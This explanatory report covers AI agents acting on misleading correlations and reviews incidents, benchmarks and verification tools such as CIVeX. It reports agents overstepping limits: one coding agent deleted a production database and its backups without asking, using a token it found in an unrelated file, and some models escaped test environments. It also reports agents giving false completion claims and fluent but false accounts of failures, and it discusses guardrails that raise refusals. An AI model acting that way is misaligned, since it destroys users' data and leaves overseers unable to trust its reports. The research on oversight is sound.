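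According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login credentials didn't match. Without asking anyone, it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway's tokens permitted every operation, including irreversible deletions. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the incident to a misinterpreted task.

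The agent was wrong about what its action would do, but the reported causes are the misread task and the token's permissions, not a pattern in past data. The case would count as harm from a misleading correlation if, for example, investigators found that the agent deleted the volume because it had read records in which deleting a volume was followed by a successful login.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analyses 547 incidents with coding agents that people reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In 170 of them, the agent's actions led to data loss. The severe incidents often involved unauthorised changes, misleading claims that a task was complete, or a failure to stop safely. Some of these incidents could have involved actions based on misleading patterns, but these categories describe what an agent did and don't identify such cases.

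TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) covers several incidents from that summer in which models got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. It attributes several of these to unintended openings, such as an internet connection or a configuration error. The article also includes an engineer's hypothetical scenario, similar to the restart example, in which an agent tries to restore an unhealthy service and makes the situation worse with each action.

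### Why the public record is so thin

None of the incidents with language-model agents described so far has all three kinds of evidence. This doesn't mean that such harm is rare. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares failures described in research papers with failures reported on GitHub, and warns that the differences may reflect what each source makes visible rather than how common the failures are. An action with a slightly harmful average effect is much harder to notice than a missing database.

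The restart example shows how such harm stays hidden. Operators restarted 500 services, and 350 recovered. Based on the recovery rates for services left alone, 400 would have recovered without a restart. The restarts therefore led to 50 fewer recoveries, but nobody can identify which services they harmed. An engineer reading the log would see 350 apparent successes and 150 incidents that were probably difficult anyway.

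Language-model agents can also hide failures by explaining them away. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied 22 incidents over eight weeks in one continuously running agent system. It calls failures "fail-plausible" when the agent gives its user a fluent but false account of what happened. Each incident has a full analysis of its causes, so detailed records are feasible. But a study of one system can't establish how common such failures are elsewhere.

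Official reporting doesn't supply the missing evidence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main reporting frameworks. The EU's AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents in which harm has occurred, which excludes near misses like the pneumonia model. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but no widely adopted system does so for AI.

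The European Commission's draft report form covers what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to a later report. The OECD's framework covers whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and includes more specific categories such as human error and overreliance. A company could report all of this truthfully after a harmful restart without recording why the agent expected the restart to help.

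Public databases contain even less information about causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that these databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, and lack the agent's activity logs and details of the system and its tools. For example, the AI Incident Database attributes a chatbot's offensive remarks to "distributional bias", but the public information isn't enough to determine whether the fault began with instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

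Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep everything the agent received and produced, including its written reasoning, along with the exact model version and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. They warn that the written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. For example, an agent may write that it restarted a service because of an error message when a remembered incident was the deciding factor.

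How long a developer keeps this material also matters. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar initial period, extended if an investigation is needed. That is long enough to start investigating a deleted database. But the phone company needed three months to measure its extra churn. If an agent had made the calls, its logs could have been deleted by then.

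### What a report would need to contain

For an agent that restarts services, an incident report would need the following evidence to show that a misleading correlation had done harm:

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Was there a misleading pattern? | The past incidents that the agent learned from or looked up, and an account of how operators had decided which services to restart |
| Did the agent act on it? | Repeated reruns of the same model version in the same situation, with and without those past incidents |
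| What did restarting do? | Results from similar incidents in which a random draw decided whether the agent restarted the service |

The records that Ezell and colleagues recommend would help greatly in answering the second question. They also want developers to give investigators secure access to the model and its surrounding software for serious incidents, so they can reconstruct what happened. A rerun would then work like the experiments with planted tags. If the agent restarts the service much less often without the past incidents, they influenced its choice. If the pattern comes from training, investigators can't simply remove it and would have to alter the suspected cue in the agent's input instead.

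The effect of restarting is harder to establish from one incident, because nobody can observe the same service both restarted and left alone. An investigation can sometimes establish it, for instance by finding that a restart erased data the service needed to recover. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from many incidents, and the company must have randomly chosen some services to leave alone before anyone suspected a problem.

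## Can more data or a more capable model remove the problem?

Larger models and datasets should reduce some of the failures described so far, since many involved small models, short logs or flawed training. But a log can also lack information the agent needs, as the restart log lacked severity. A smaller example shows the consequences of such a gap.

### One log, two causal models

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to install a new version of some software on every server. In the log, T is 1 if a server runs the new version and 0 if it runs the old one, and Y is 1 if the server responds quickly and 0 if it is slow. T and Y are each 1 in half of the records, and they have the same value in 80% of all records.

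Two causal models can produce this log. In the direct model, administrators choose the version by coin toss, and Y then matches T 80% of the time because the new version makes servers faster. In the common-cause model, the version has no effect on speed. Half the servers have newer hardware, which the log doesn't record. Newer servers tend to be fast, and administrators tend to install the new version on them. If T and Y each match the hardware 88.7% of the time, independently of each other, they agree in 0.887² + 0.113² ≈ 80% of records.

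| | Direct model | Common-cause model |
|---|---|---|
| New version, fast | 40% of records | 40% of records |
| New version, slow | 10% | 10% |
| Old version, fast | 10% | 10% |
| Old version, slow | 40% | 40% |
| Fast if the agent installs the new version | 80% | 50% |
| Fast if the agent installs the old version | 20% | 50% |

Any calculation on this log gives the same result whichever model is true. A learner that predicts 80% of servers will be fast after the upgrade is right if the direct model is true and 30 points too high if the common-cause model is true. An estimate of 65% is 15 points off in either case, which is the smallest possible worst-case error. As with the restart log, neither more records nor a more capable learner would change this. Adding a hardware column to the log could help, provided no other cause was missing.

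*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that this kind of ambiguity is the rule. For almost every causal model, another model produces the same observations but implies a different effect for some action. "Almost every" means that the exceptions make up a share of zero among all possible models. The result holds for any amount of data and computing time. It applies only to data without added causal assumptions, and observations may still settle some questions about actions.

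Knowing how people chose their actions can be enough to remove the problem, as with the priority label in the restart example. In a hypothetical log from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't, but survival would be 25% if everyone took it and 40% if nobody did. An analyst can calculate those last two rates from the same log if they know that doctors based their decisions on a recorded symptom and otherwise chose at random.

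Acting on a system can require more information than predicting it, and the difference can also grow with the size of the system. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems of n variables in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every question about observations, but describing the effects of interventions takes a number of bits that grows with n². A model could therefore predict such a system perfectly and contain almost no information about the effects of actions. These are worst cases, but they show why better prediction doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

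### Logs that contain experiments

The limit applies to observational data, but training data often also include records of interventions. Scientific articles and engineers' accounts of debugging, for example, describe what somebody deliberately changed and what happened next. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that such records are still interventional data when a model learns from them passively.

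In one experiment, an agent was trained purely by behavioural cloning, which meant imitating an expert. Each episode had a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. The expert set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then chose the action that would raise a given variable the most. D never influenced E in the training graphs, but it strongly influenced E in the test graphs, and the agent had to discover this by experimenting. The agent earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations. Observation alone was not enough, so the agent had to be able to intervene during the test.

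This is consistent with Ortega and colleagues' finding that agents trained to imitate an expert mistake their own actions for evidence. The results differ because the expert in their study knew something the learner couldn't see, while the expert here relied on experimental results that the learner could also see.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, by choosing an object and changing one of its features. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of these properties ever mattered. When the third property mattered, the model could find the right answer only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

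An agent can therefore learn from a fixed dataset how to experiment. In the server example, it could learn to change the version on some machines and compare their speeds, but it would still have to run that experiment to find out the effect. The tests also used small systems and, for the cloned agent, an unlimited supply of expert demonstrations. A restart log contains few deliberate experiments.

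Language models also bring background knowledge. A model trained on technical manuals may have learned that companies often install new software on new hardware first. That would be a reason from outside the log to take the common-cause model seriously, although this company may not follow that practice.

*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that agents should not supply a causal graph's arrows, their directions or even prior probabilities, because users can't tell whether these rest on evidence or on associations in text and invented mechanisms. Under its proposal, agents would inspect data and explain assumptions, while causal claims would come from data, formal algorithms and experts. This seems too strict for suggestions that someone can check. For example, if an agent asks whether hardware affected the choice of version, an administrator can look it up. The danger is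 that the agent treats its guess as established and acts on it.

### What a robust agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well under enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. This can look like a way around the limit. The paper measures performance by regret, δ, which is the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible one. The changes include setting any variable to a fixed value, shifting it, and choosing among such changes at random. If the agent's regret is at most δ after every such change, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's choices alone. The error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and is zero when the agent is optimal.

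The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's best choice changes. Suppose an agent earns a reward for guessing correctly whether a server is fast. It is told that the server has just received the new version, but that with probability p somebody has deliberately slowed it down. In the direct model, the server is fast with probability 0.8 · (1 − p). This falls below one half when p passes 0.375, so an optimal agent switches its guess from "fast" to "slow" there. An observer who sees that switch can calculate the effect of installing the new version as 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. In the common-cause model, the probability is 0.5 · (1 − p), so an optimal agent guesses "slow" for any p above zero. An agent that does well in whichever situation it faces must therefore have the information that distinguishes the two models.

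The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must do well after changes to every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe. It must know which change has occurred, and the best decision must depend on the state of the environment. The theorem also excludes a negligible set of finely balanced environments. Finally, the agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward, so the theorem doesn't cover the restart agent, whose purpose is to affect the service. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, provides an extension of this kind.

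Even with that extension, the theorem would describe what a robust agent contains, not how to produce one. Richens and Everitt say that training across many environments creates an incentive to learn a causal model, but that an agent cannot learn a causal model its training data do not identify. The theorem therefore supports the limit in the case of the server log. The log does not determine the causal model, so no method of training on the log alone can reliably produce an agent that copes with version changes.

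### Can language models infer causes from correlations?

Logs with more than two variables sometimes show which way an arrow points. Among all machines in the help-desk example, full disks and network faults are unrelated, but both correlate with tickets. If there are no hidden common causes and no effects that happen to cancel out, tickets must be an effect of both. But a chain, V₁ → V₂ → V₃, and a fork, V₁ ← V₂ → V₃, imply the same independences, so data of this kind can't distinguish them.

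Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, studied how well language models reason about such patterns. They used Corr2Cause, a benchmark in which a model is told which of two to six variables correlate and which are independent, and must decide whether a causal claim follows. Performance is measured by F1 score, out of 100, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. When asked directly, GPT-4 scored 29.1 and the newer GLM-5.1 scored 34.2.

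The paper explains the failure with a bound on how differently a model can score a right and a wrong answer:

s(right) − s(wrong) ≤ B · κ · √(2δ)

Here δ measures how different the two cases are in the model's internal representation, κ limits the size of that representation, and B limits the size of the weights applied to it. As the number of variables d grows, cases can differ in only a few words of a long description. The paper estimates that δ then shrinks like 1/d², so the bound shrinks like 1/d. Going from 6 to 24 variables would cut the bound to about a quarter. But the proof covers only "lazy" training, in which a model's internal features barely change, so it does not show that language models in general must fail.

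Roy and Parbhoo's remedy, A-CBO, leaves the language model unchanged and moves the choice of graph to a separate program. The model proposes candidate graphs. The program then finds a question to which the candidates imply different answers, such as whether V₃ would change if somebody set V₁, and the model answers it by majority vote. The program multiplies each candidate's probability by 0.9 if the candidate predicted that answer and by 0.1 if it didn't, then rescales the results. This repeats for up to 20 rounds. With A-CBO, GLM-5.1's score rose from 34.2 to 93.2, and that of the much smaller LLaMA-7B rose from 26.8 to 72.6. A LLaMA-7B trained on about 200,000 examples scored 92.0 without A-CBO.

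Despite the paper's title, the "interventions" in this procedure are only questions to the same language model, so they add no evidence about the world. They can still help on Corr2Cause, where a claim counts as true only if it holds in every graph that fits the description. The description therefore determines the answer, and A-CBO helps the model work it out in smaller steps. But if the program asked the model whether a new software version would speed up the servers, the model could only guess.

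The results on larger graphs (7 to 24 variables) are weaker evidence because the correct answer in that test is always "no", so a program that rejected every claim would score 100%. GLM-5.1's average accuracy is 83.2% in one table and 86.0% in another.

### When models choose their own experiments

Other tests simulate a system that responds when the agent changes it. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model examines measurements of crystals, changes the properties of one crystal and predicts the resonance frequency of another. With six variables and only observations to work from, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of cases, but its causal graphs had an F1 of only 47 out of 100. When it could also run experiments, the F1 rose to 80 but correct predictions fell to 80%, so judging by predictions alone would have favored the setup that produced worse causal graphs.

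Agents in *CausaLab* typically used only about half of the experiments available to them. Failed runs tended to end with a hypothesis that contradicted data the agent had already collected. Adding a single instruction to check the hypothesis against those data raised GPT-5-mini's correct predictions on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%.

Having interventions is of little use to a model that can't interpret the results. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, compared two language models with PC, a standard algorithm that tests for independences, on small systems with few observations. These are the F1 scores for the arrows they found:

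| Method | Observations only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC with a simple rule for choosing interventions | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |

Random graphs scored 23.6%. PC scored low without interventions partly because it leaves an arrow without a direction when the data don't determine one. Interventions supplied many of the missing directions. The language models assigned directions to more arrows from the start and gained little or nothing from experimenting.

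*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test and the closest to an operator's job. It gave agents simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had dropped. Each system had about 25 controls, and correlations in its data could be misleading because of confounding, selection or other problems. An agent could run 15 experiments before recommending a fix. A fix counted as working if it achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement, but the researchers accepted an answer only if the agent also explained the cause correctly.

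GPT-6 Astra's answers passed in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%. The following figures, from one run per model, show the share of investigations that reached each stage:

| Model | Tested a useful control on its own | In the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended one | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
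| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

The GPT-6 models usually found a relevant control but often missed the right dose or a second control that had to change with it. Opus more often failed to test a control in the helpful direction, and misleading correlations can hide which direction that is. When two independent causes had reduced the output, none of these models found a working fix in more than 6% of systems. Gemini did well on separate tasks that specified the causal question, so answering such a question and deciding what to investigate appear to be different skills.

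A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested them found a working fix in 51% of systems, nearly matching GPT-6 Astra's 53%. Correlations are evidently useful for choosing which controls to test, even when they are too misleading to act on without a test. The program had an advantage in memory, because the agents saw only their latest result and their own notes unless they reanalysed stored data. Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56% when it had the full history.

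These results may understate how well the models would do in a familiar system. Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' effects at random, so the models could not rely on knowledge of real greenhouses or data centres. The main comparison also used only 54 systems, and GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance rate varied from 22% to 43% between runs.

### Which part capability can reduce

The agents could have avoided much of what went wrong in these tests by using the evidence and experiments available to them. A more capable model could choose better experiments, combine fixes and notice when its hypothesis contradicts its data. Given only a log, it could also recognise a collider, find the right variables to adjust for or suspect that an important one is missing. But greater skill does not always protect against misleading cues. In the tool-use experiments, a planted tag had a clear effect only on the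 task that the model had learned.

However well an agent reasons, it cannot determine which causal model is correct when several fit the evidence and the stated assumptions equally well. If the restart log omits severity, even a perfect reasoner would need a record of severity, reliable information about how operators chose which services to restart, or results from new restarts whose timing did not depend on the incident. A capable agent should recognise that it lacks this information and say what is missing.

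## How can an agent check an action's effect before taking it?

Before an agent restarts a service, software can check that the command is valid, that the agent is allowed to run it, and that the restart is likely to help. The first two checks depend only on the command, the rules and the current state of the system. The third has to predict the restart's effect, and if it relies on the restart log, it can be misled by the same correlations as the agent.

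An agent needs to check an action's effect even when its diagnosis is correct. *Incident-Arena* (2026) cites the R2Act study, in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action.

### Valid and permitted calls

*Prefix Executability* (2026) defines when a tool call can run. The tool must be available, the arguments must have the right format, every stated precondition must hold, and any earlier result the call refers to must exist and have the right type. Ordinary code can check all four conditions.

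In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested permission checks on a simulated airline's customer-service agent. The airline's tools carried out any valid request, so the agent could cancel a non-refundable booking without an error message. When the agent ran on the small model GPT-4o mini, 78% of its failures were silent in this way. The researchers wrote four short programs, called gates, that read the booking database before each change and block the change if it breaks a rule. With the gates, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%.

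Nearly all the gain came from the cancellation gate, which was right all 161 times it blocked a cancellation. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks, so even simple rules need auditing. The cancellation gate works because the database shows whether the airline's rules allow a refund, but an agent considering a restart has no database entry that shows whether it will help.

### Checks that predict consequences

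*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model draws a causal diagram before it acts. The model lists its possible decisions, the circumstances and the goals, such as protecting privacy, and connects them with arrows. It then consults the diagram at each step and updates it when it learns something new. On risky smartphone tasks, an agent using GPT-4o refused 80% of requests with these updates and 37% without them. In one task, the user asked the agent to share the latest text message, which contained a verification code. The agent noticed the privacy risk and asked for consent.

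The diagram describes risks that the model can already identify and contains no estimates from data. It could remind an agent that a restart might interrupt users, but it couldn't show whether restarts raise or lower the recovery rate. Using the diagram also made each action about three times as expensive.

Other checks simulate the action. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, which tries each proposed repair in a simplified copy of the system. It runs the repair automatically if the simulated damage is small or easy to undo, and otherwise asks a person. In tests with five kinds of fault, the share of healthy services that a repair damaged fell from 25.6% to 5.2%, while people had to review 35% of the actions. The simulation assumes that the map of dependencies between services is complete. It is also better at catching side effects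 than at catching useless repairs. If the diagnosis is wrong and restarting the blamed service looks harmless in the copy, GuardedAct may restart it.

An agent can also use records of past repairs to check a new one. The system in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates a repair's chance of success partly from the eight most similar incidents in the log. It blocks repairs that could affect too many services, would be hard to undo, or would have too uncertain a result. On the TrainTicket booking system, 11.2% of its decisions led to a failed or harmful repair, compared with 18.3% for a fixed list of repairs. The repair system passed 36.5% of decisions to people.

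That log was unusually easy to learn from because the researchers generated it with a simulated operator who chose actions partly at random. In the restart log that omits severity, incidents that look alike would recover 70% of the time after a restart and 50% of the time without one. The system measures uncertainty by how much five models trained on the same log disagree. All five would learn these misleading rates, so their disagreement would not reveal the error.

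Language models can make the predictions too, with mixed results. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast the consequences of each action and blocked the action if the model predicted a safety violation. In office-style digital tasks, this raised GPT-5.6-Terra's safety score from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100 but lowered its task completion score from 89.8 to 85.2. In household tasks, the share of tasks completed safely rose from 20% to 33% for one model and fell from 28% to 21% for another. Across the models, the check increased token use in the digital tasks about sixfold. Some of the safety gains remained when the researchers corrupted the forecasts, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider.

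### How CIVeX reaches a verdict

CIVeX (Rovai, May 2026) checks whether the available data can establish an action's effect. The agent submits the variable it would set, the new value, the outcome the action is meant to improve, the action's cost and whether the action is reversible. CIVeX turns this proposal into a causal query, E[Y | do(T = t)], which is the average value of the outcome Y if the agent sets the variable T to t.

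CIVeX then needs a causal graph, which Rovai calls the committed graph. Somebody must supply it in advance because the program doesn't learn one from data. In the graph, a two-headed arrow, T ↔ Y, means that a hidden cause affects both the action (T) and the outcome (Y).

CIVeX next runs the identification test, which uses only the graph, not the log. It searches the graph for recorded variables that satisfy the backdoor criterion. It can also use frontdoor adjustment, which relies on a recorded variable that carries the action's whole effect. A two-headed arrow between T and Y makes backdoor adjustment impossible, because no recorded variable can block that path.

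If the effect is identifiable, CIVeX estimates it from the log by regression. With θ̂ for the estimated effect of taking the action and SE for its standard error, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is

LCB = θ̂ − 1.645 · SE

If the assumptions hold, the true effect falls below this bound at most 5% of the time. The bound is one-sided because only an overestimate can make a harmful action look beneficial. There are four possible verdicts:

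| Is the effect identifiable? | Further condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The bound is at least zero and the cost is within the limit | EXECUTE |
| Yes | The bound is below zero or the cost is too high | REJECT |
| No | The action is reversible and the cost is within the limit | EXPERIMENT |
| No | The action is irreversible or the cost is too high | ABSTAIN |

CIVeX can return REJECT because the evidence is too imprecise, even if the action isn't harmful. For example, an estimated benefit of 3.10 with a standard error of 2 has a lower bound of −0.19, so CIVeX would reject the action.

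Each EXECUTE verdict comes with a causal certificate that records the graph, the assumptions, the argument for identifiability, the estimate and its bound, the limit on risk, and a digital fingerprint of the data. An auditor can use it to repeat the decision later. If engineers can't agree on one graph, CIVeX can take several and approve an action only if it passes under all of them, though the published tests used one graph at a time.

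### Adding a database index

Rovai's worked example is an agent that wants to add an index to a database table. An index speeds up searches but takes work to maintain whenever the data change. T is 1 if the table has the index, and Y is the time saved in milliseconds. In the graph, the numbers of queries and writes both influence whether a table has an index and how much time the index saves. The log contains both numbers, so adjusting for them is enough to estimate the index's effect.

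The regression estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower bound of 2.85. The action's cost is 0.05 on the benchmark's scale, below the limit of 0.5. The verdict is EXECUTE.

Now suppose that administrators give some tables extra attention, adding indexes and rewriting slow queries by hand, but the log doesn't record the attention or the rewriting. The graph now needs a two-headed arrow between T and Y. The same regression on the same log would still give 3.10 and 2.85, but the identification test fails, so CIVeX doesn't use those numbers.

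An index takes few resources and is easy to remove, so the verdict becomes EXPERIMENT. The agent must collect data from tables randomly assigned to get the index or not, then submit the action again. If the action were irreversible, the verdict would be ABSTAIN.

### What the safety bound covers

One of the two propositions Rovai proves is about a verifier that approves every action that correlates with better outcomes in the log. The verifier's rate of false executions (harmful actions it approves) is at least the share of proposed actions that are harmful but look beneficial. This follows almost directly from the definitions.

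The other proposition limits CIVeX's false executions:

P(EXECUTE and θ < 0) ≤ α

Here θ is the true effect, and α is 5% for a 95% bound. The proof assumes that the graph is correct, that both decisions had some chance of happening within each group, and that the confidence bound is valid. It also assumes that acting on one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. This assumption can easily fail in a cloud service, where restarting one program can disturb others that depend on it.

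The limit applies to all proposed actions, not only to those that CIVeX approves. If an agent proposed 1,000 actions that each did very slight harm, CIVeX could approve about 50 of them, and every approved action would be harmful. The proof doesn't establish a limit per executed action, although the paper sometimes describes the result that way.

### Results on the benchmark

Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 simulated decisions in six areas, including database indexes, service restarts and caches. About half of the proposed actions in each area were beneficial, so an action's name wasn't a useful guide to whether to approve it. The confounding was moderate in 1,050 cases and adversarial in the other 840. In the adversarial cases, the hidden cause was strong enough, and acted in the right direction, to make harmful actions look beneficial and vice versa.

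A correct decision earns points equal to the size of the action's effect, and a harmful action loses as many. Failing to take a beneficial action loses 30% of its effect, and acting has a small cost. The table shows average scores and, in brackets, the share of all proposed actions that were harmful and went ahead:

| Method | Moderate confounding | Adversarial confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle that knows the true effects | 2.90 (0%) | 2.76 (0%) |
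| CIVeX | 2.29 (0%) | 2.23 (0%) |
| CIVeX without experiments | 2.04 (0%) | 0.99 (0%) |
| Policy gate | 2.90 (0%) | −0.27 (28.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning step by step | 2.28 (0.2%) | 1.65 (0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning step by step | 2.08 (2.3%) | 1.82 (1.0%) |
| Refusing everything | 1.43 (0%) | 0.99 (0%) |

CIVeX had no false executions in the 1,890 cases. Under adversarial confounding, it decided correctly in 84.9% of cases, and its only mistakes were failing to take beneficial actions.

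The policy gate approves actions largely based on the association in the log. Under moderate confounding, it made the right decision every time, as the oracle did, while CIVeX was right in 79.9% of cases. In a separate series of tests, the gate's false executions rose from 0% when the hidden cause had a strength of 1.0 to 5.1% at 2.0 and 30.5% at 2.5, the adversarial setting. CIVeX's caution is therefore worthwhile only where confounding is strong enough to reverse the apparent effect of many actions. The benchmark creates such cases by design, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are in real logs.

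CIVeX's advantage under adversarial confounding also depends entirely on experiments. When Rovai replaced every EXPERIMENT verdict with ABSTAIN, the score dropped to 0.99, the same as for refusing everything. In the full test, the benchmark marked experiments as available and supplied an ideal randomized one whenever CIVeX asked. A follow-up paper describes a similar version of the benchmark in which each experiment has 500 rows. With those settings, a typical effect is at least eight times the experiment's standard error, so the experiment could hardly get the direction wrong. The identification test correctly kept CIVeX from trusting the log, but CIVeX needed the experiments to find the beneficial actions.

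### Claude as the verifier

The two Claude models received the same graph as CIVeX, a summary of the data that included the adjusted estimate and its confidence interval, and two worked examples. Their instructions were to approve an action only if its effect was identifiable and the interval's lower bound was at least zero.

When Opus had to answer in one word, it approved harmful actions in 5.7% of cases under moderate confounding and 10.2% under adversarial confounding. Reasoning step by step nearly eliminated these mistakes, but Opus then approved too few beneficial actions. Under adversarial confounding, it correctly approved actions in 20.0% of cases, compared with 39.4% for CIVeX. Sonnet approved more beneficial actions than Opus in this setting but still approved some harmful ones.

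The models only had to apply a stated rule to a graph and numbers that someone else had prepared, which ordinary code does reliably. An agent could use a language model to describe the proposed action and a program to apply the rule. The results cover two models and two kinds of prompt, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. The results also don't show how well a model would do if it could run the identification test as a tool.

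### Tests on other data

Rovai also tried CIVeX on three datasets from outside the benchmark. One of them, IHDP, combines real data about infants in a health program with simulated outcomes. In 7,470 decisions about whether to treat a child, CIVeX approved 10 harmful treatments, while treating every child would have meant 487. The version without experiments also approved 10, so the reduction came from adjusting for recorded variables. This is encouraging, but the dataset is designed so that its 25 recorded variables include every confounder.

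The test on real production logs is much weaker than it looks. ZOZO, a Japanese fashion retailer, published records of product recommendations, some chosen by an algorithm and some at random. The task was to approve items with an above-average click rate, with the random recommendations serving as the correct answer. A simple rule based on the algorithm's log approved 16 of 48 items, half of them wrongly. CIVeX made no false approvals and classified 56.2% of the items correctly.

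The published percentages imply that CIVeX approved none of the 48 items. By those percentages, 27 items were at or below average, and rejecting them accounts for CIVeX's entire 56.2% score, which leaves no correct approvals. A system that refused every item would have scored the same, so the test doesn't show that CIVeX can find good actions in production data.

The last dataset comes from a job-training program. CIVeX estimated that training raised earnings by $1,676, with a lower bound of $626, and approved the training. A direct comparison of the trained and untrained groups gave $1,794. But the program had assigned people to training at random, so there was no confounding for CIVeX to detect or correct.

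### When the graph is wrong

CIVeX became more cautious when the original paper tested it with altered graphs. Rovai removed some recorded confounders from the graph and added a two-headed arrow in their place to show that something was missing. CIVeX then treated the affected actions as unidentifiable and either sent them to an experiment or abstained. It still had no false executions, but the share of cases in which it correctly approved an action fell from 32.4% to 17.9%.

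A graph that omits a hidden cause without indicating that one may exist is more dangerous. If the restart log doesn't record severity and the graph has no arrow for a hidden cause, CIVeX would estimate that restarts raise recovery by 20 percentage points, with a lower bound of about 15. It would approve the restart and issue a valid certificate, although restarts actually lower recovery by 10 points.

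*Who Verifies the Graph?* (Rovai, 2026) tested this error on 1,050 simulated actions. CIVeX had no false executions when the graph included the two-headed arrow. Without the arrow, 15.3% of all proposed actions were false executions at the original adversarial strength, and 91% of the actions that CIVeX approved were harmful. The average score fell from 2.27 to 0.35, below the 0.98 for refusing every action.

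Leaving the hidden cause out of the graph did no harm when that cause was weak. At strengths up to 1.0, the incomplete graph scored higher than the correct one (2.79 against 2.27), because CIVeX could approve actions without running experiments, which lower the score. At a strength of 3.0, 40.8% of proposed actions were false executions and every approval was wrong, yet the certificates looked as sound as they did at every other strength.

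Reversing one arrow can do even more damage. Suppose a restart directly improves a service by 1 point but also empties its cache, which makes the service 3 points worse, for a total effect of −2. Because the state of the cache is a consequence of the restart, CIVeX shouldn't adjust for it. If somebody draws the arrow from the cache to the restart instead, CIVeX treats the cache as a confounder, adjusts for it and finds an effect of +1. In simulations with effects like these, 48.9% of proposed actions were false executions, and CIVeX approved no beneficial actions. When CIVeX adjusted for a collider, it approved no harmful actions but missed most of the beneficial ones.

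Rovai also tested a safeguard that checks the estimated effect behind each approval against a randomized experiment. If the confidence intervals of the two estimates don't overlap, CIVeX decides again from the experiment's data. If no safe experiment is available, the safeguard blocks the action. When the graph omitted the hidden cause, the safeguard used 127 experiments and removed every false execution. But CIVeX still failed to take 98% of the beneficial actions, because it had wrongly rejected most of them and the safeguard checked only approvals.

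Checking the rejections as well took another 614 experiments. CIVeX then made the same decisions as with the correct graph, but it also needed the same number of experiments, 741. Leaving out the hidden cause had only made those experiments seem unnecessary. With the correct graph, CIVeX never approved an action from the log alone in these tests. It either used an experiment or abstained.

### Who could supply the graph?

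In a May paper, Rovai suggests having field experts draw the causal graph, then checking it against experimental data or testing how much a hidden cause could change the result. The company would keep signed and dated versions of the graph, monitor the recorded variables and review the graph when they shift. Standard tools exist for each step, but the paper doesn't test the process as a whole. Monitoring may also miss a change in a cause that nobody records.

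Many companies already have maps of how their services depend on one another. These maps help predict which services a restart could disturb, but they go out of date quickly. Dai and colleagues note that dependencies in some systems change within minutes. The maps also don't show why operators restarted one service and not another, and those reasons cause the confounding in the restart log. To include them in the graph, a company would have to ask the operators what they looked at before deciding, including anything they never wrote down.

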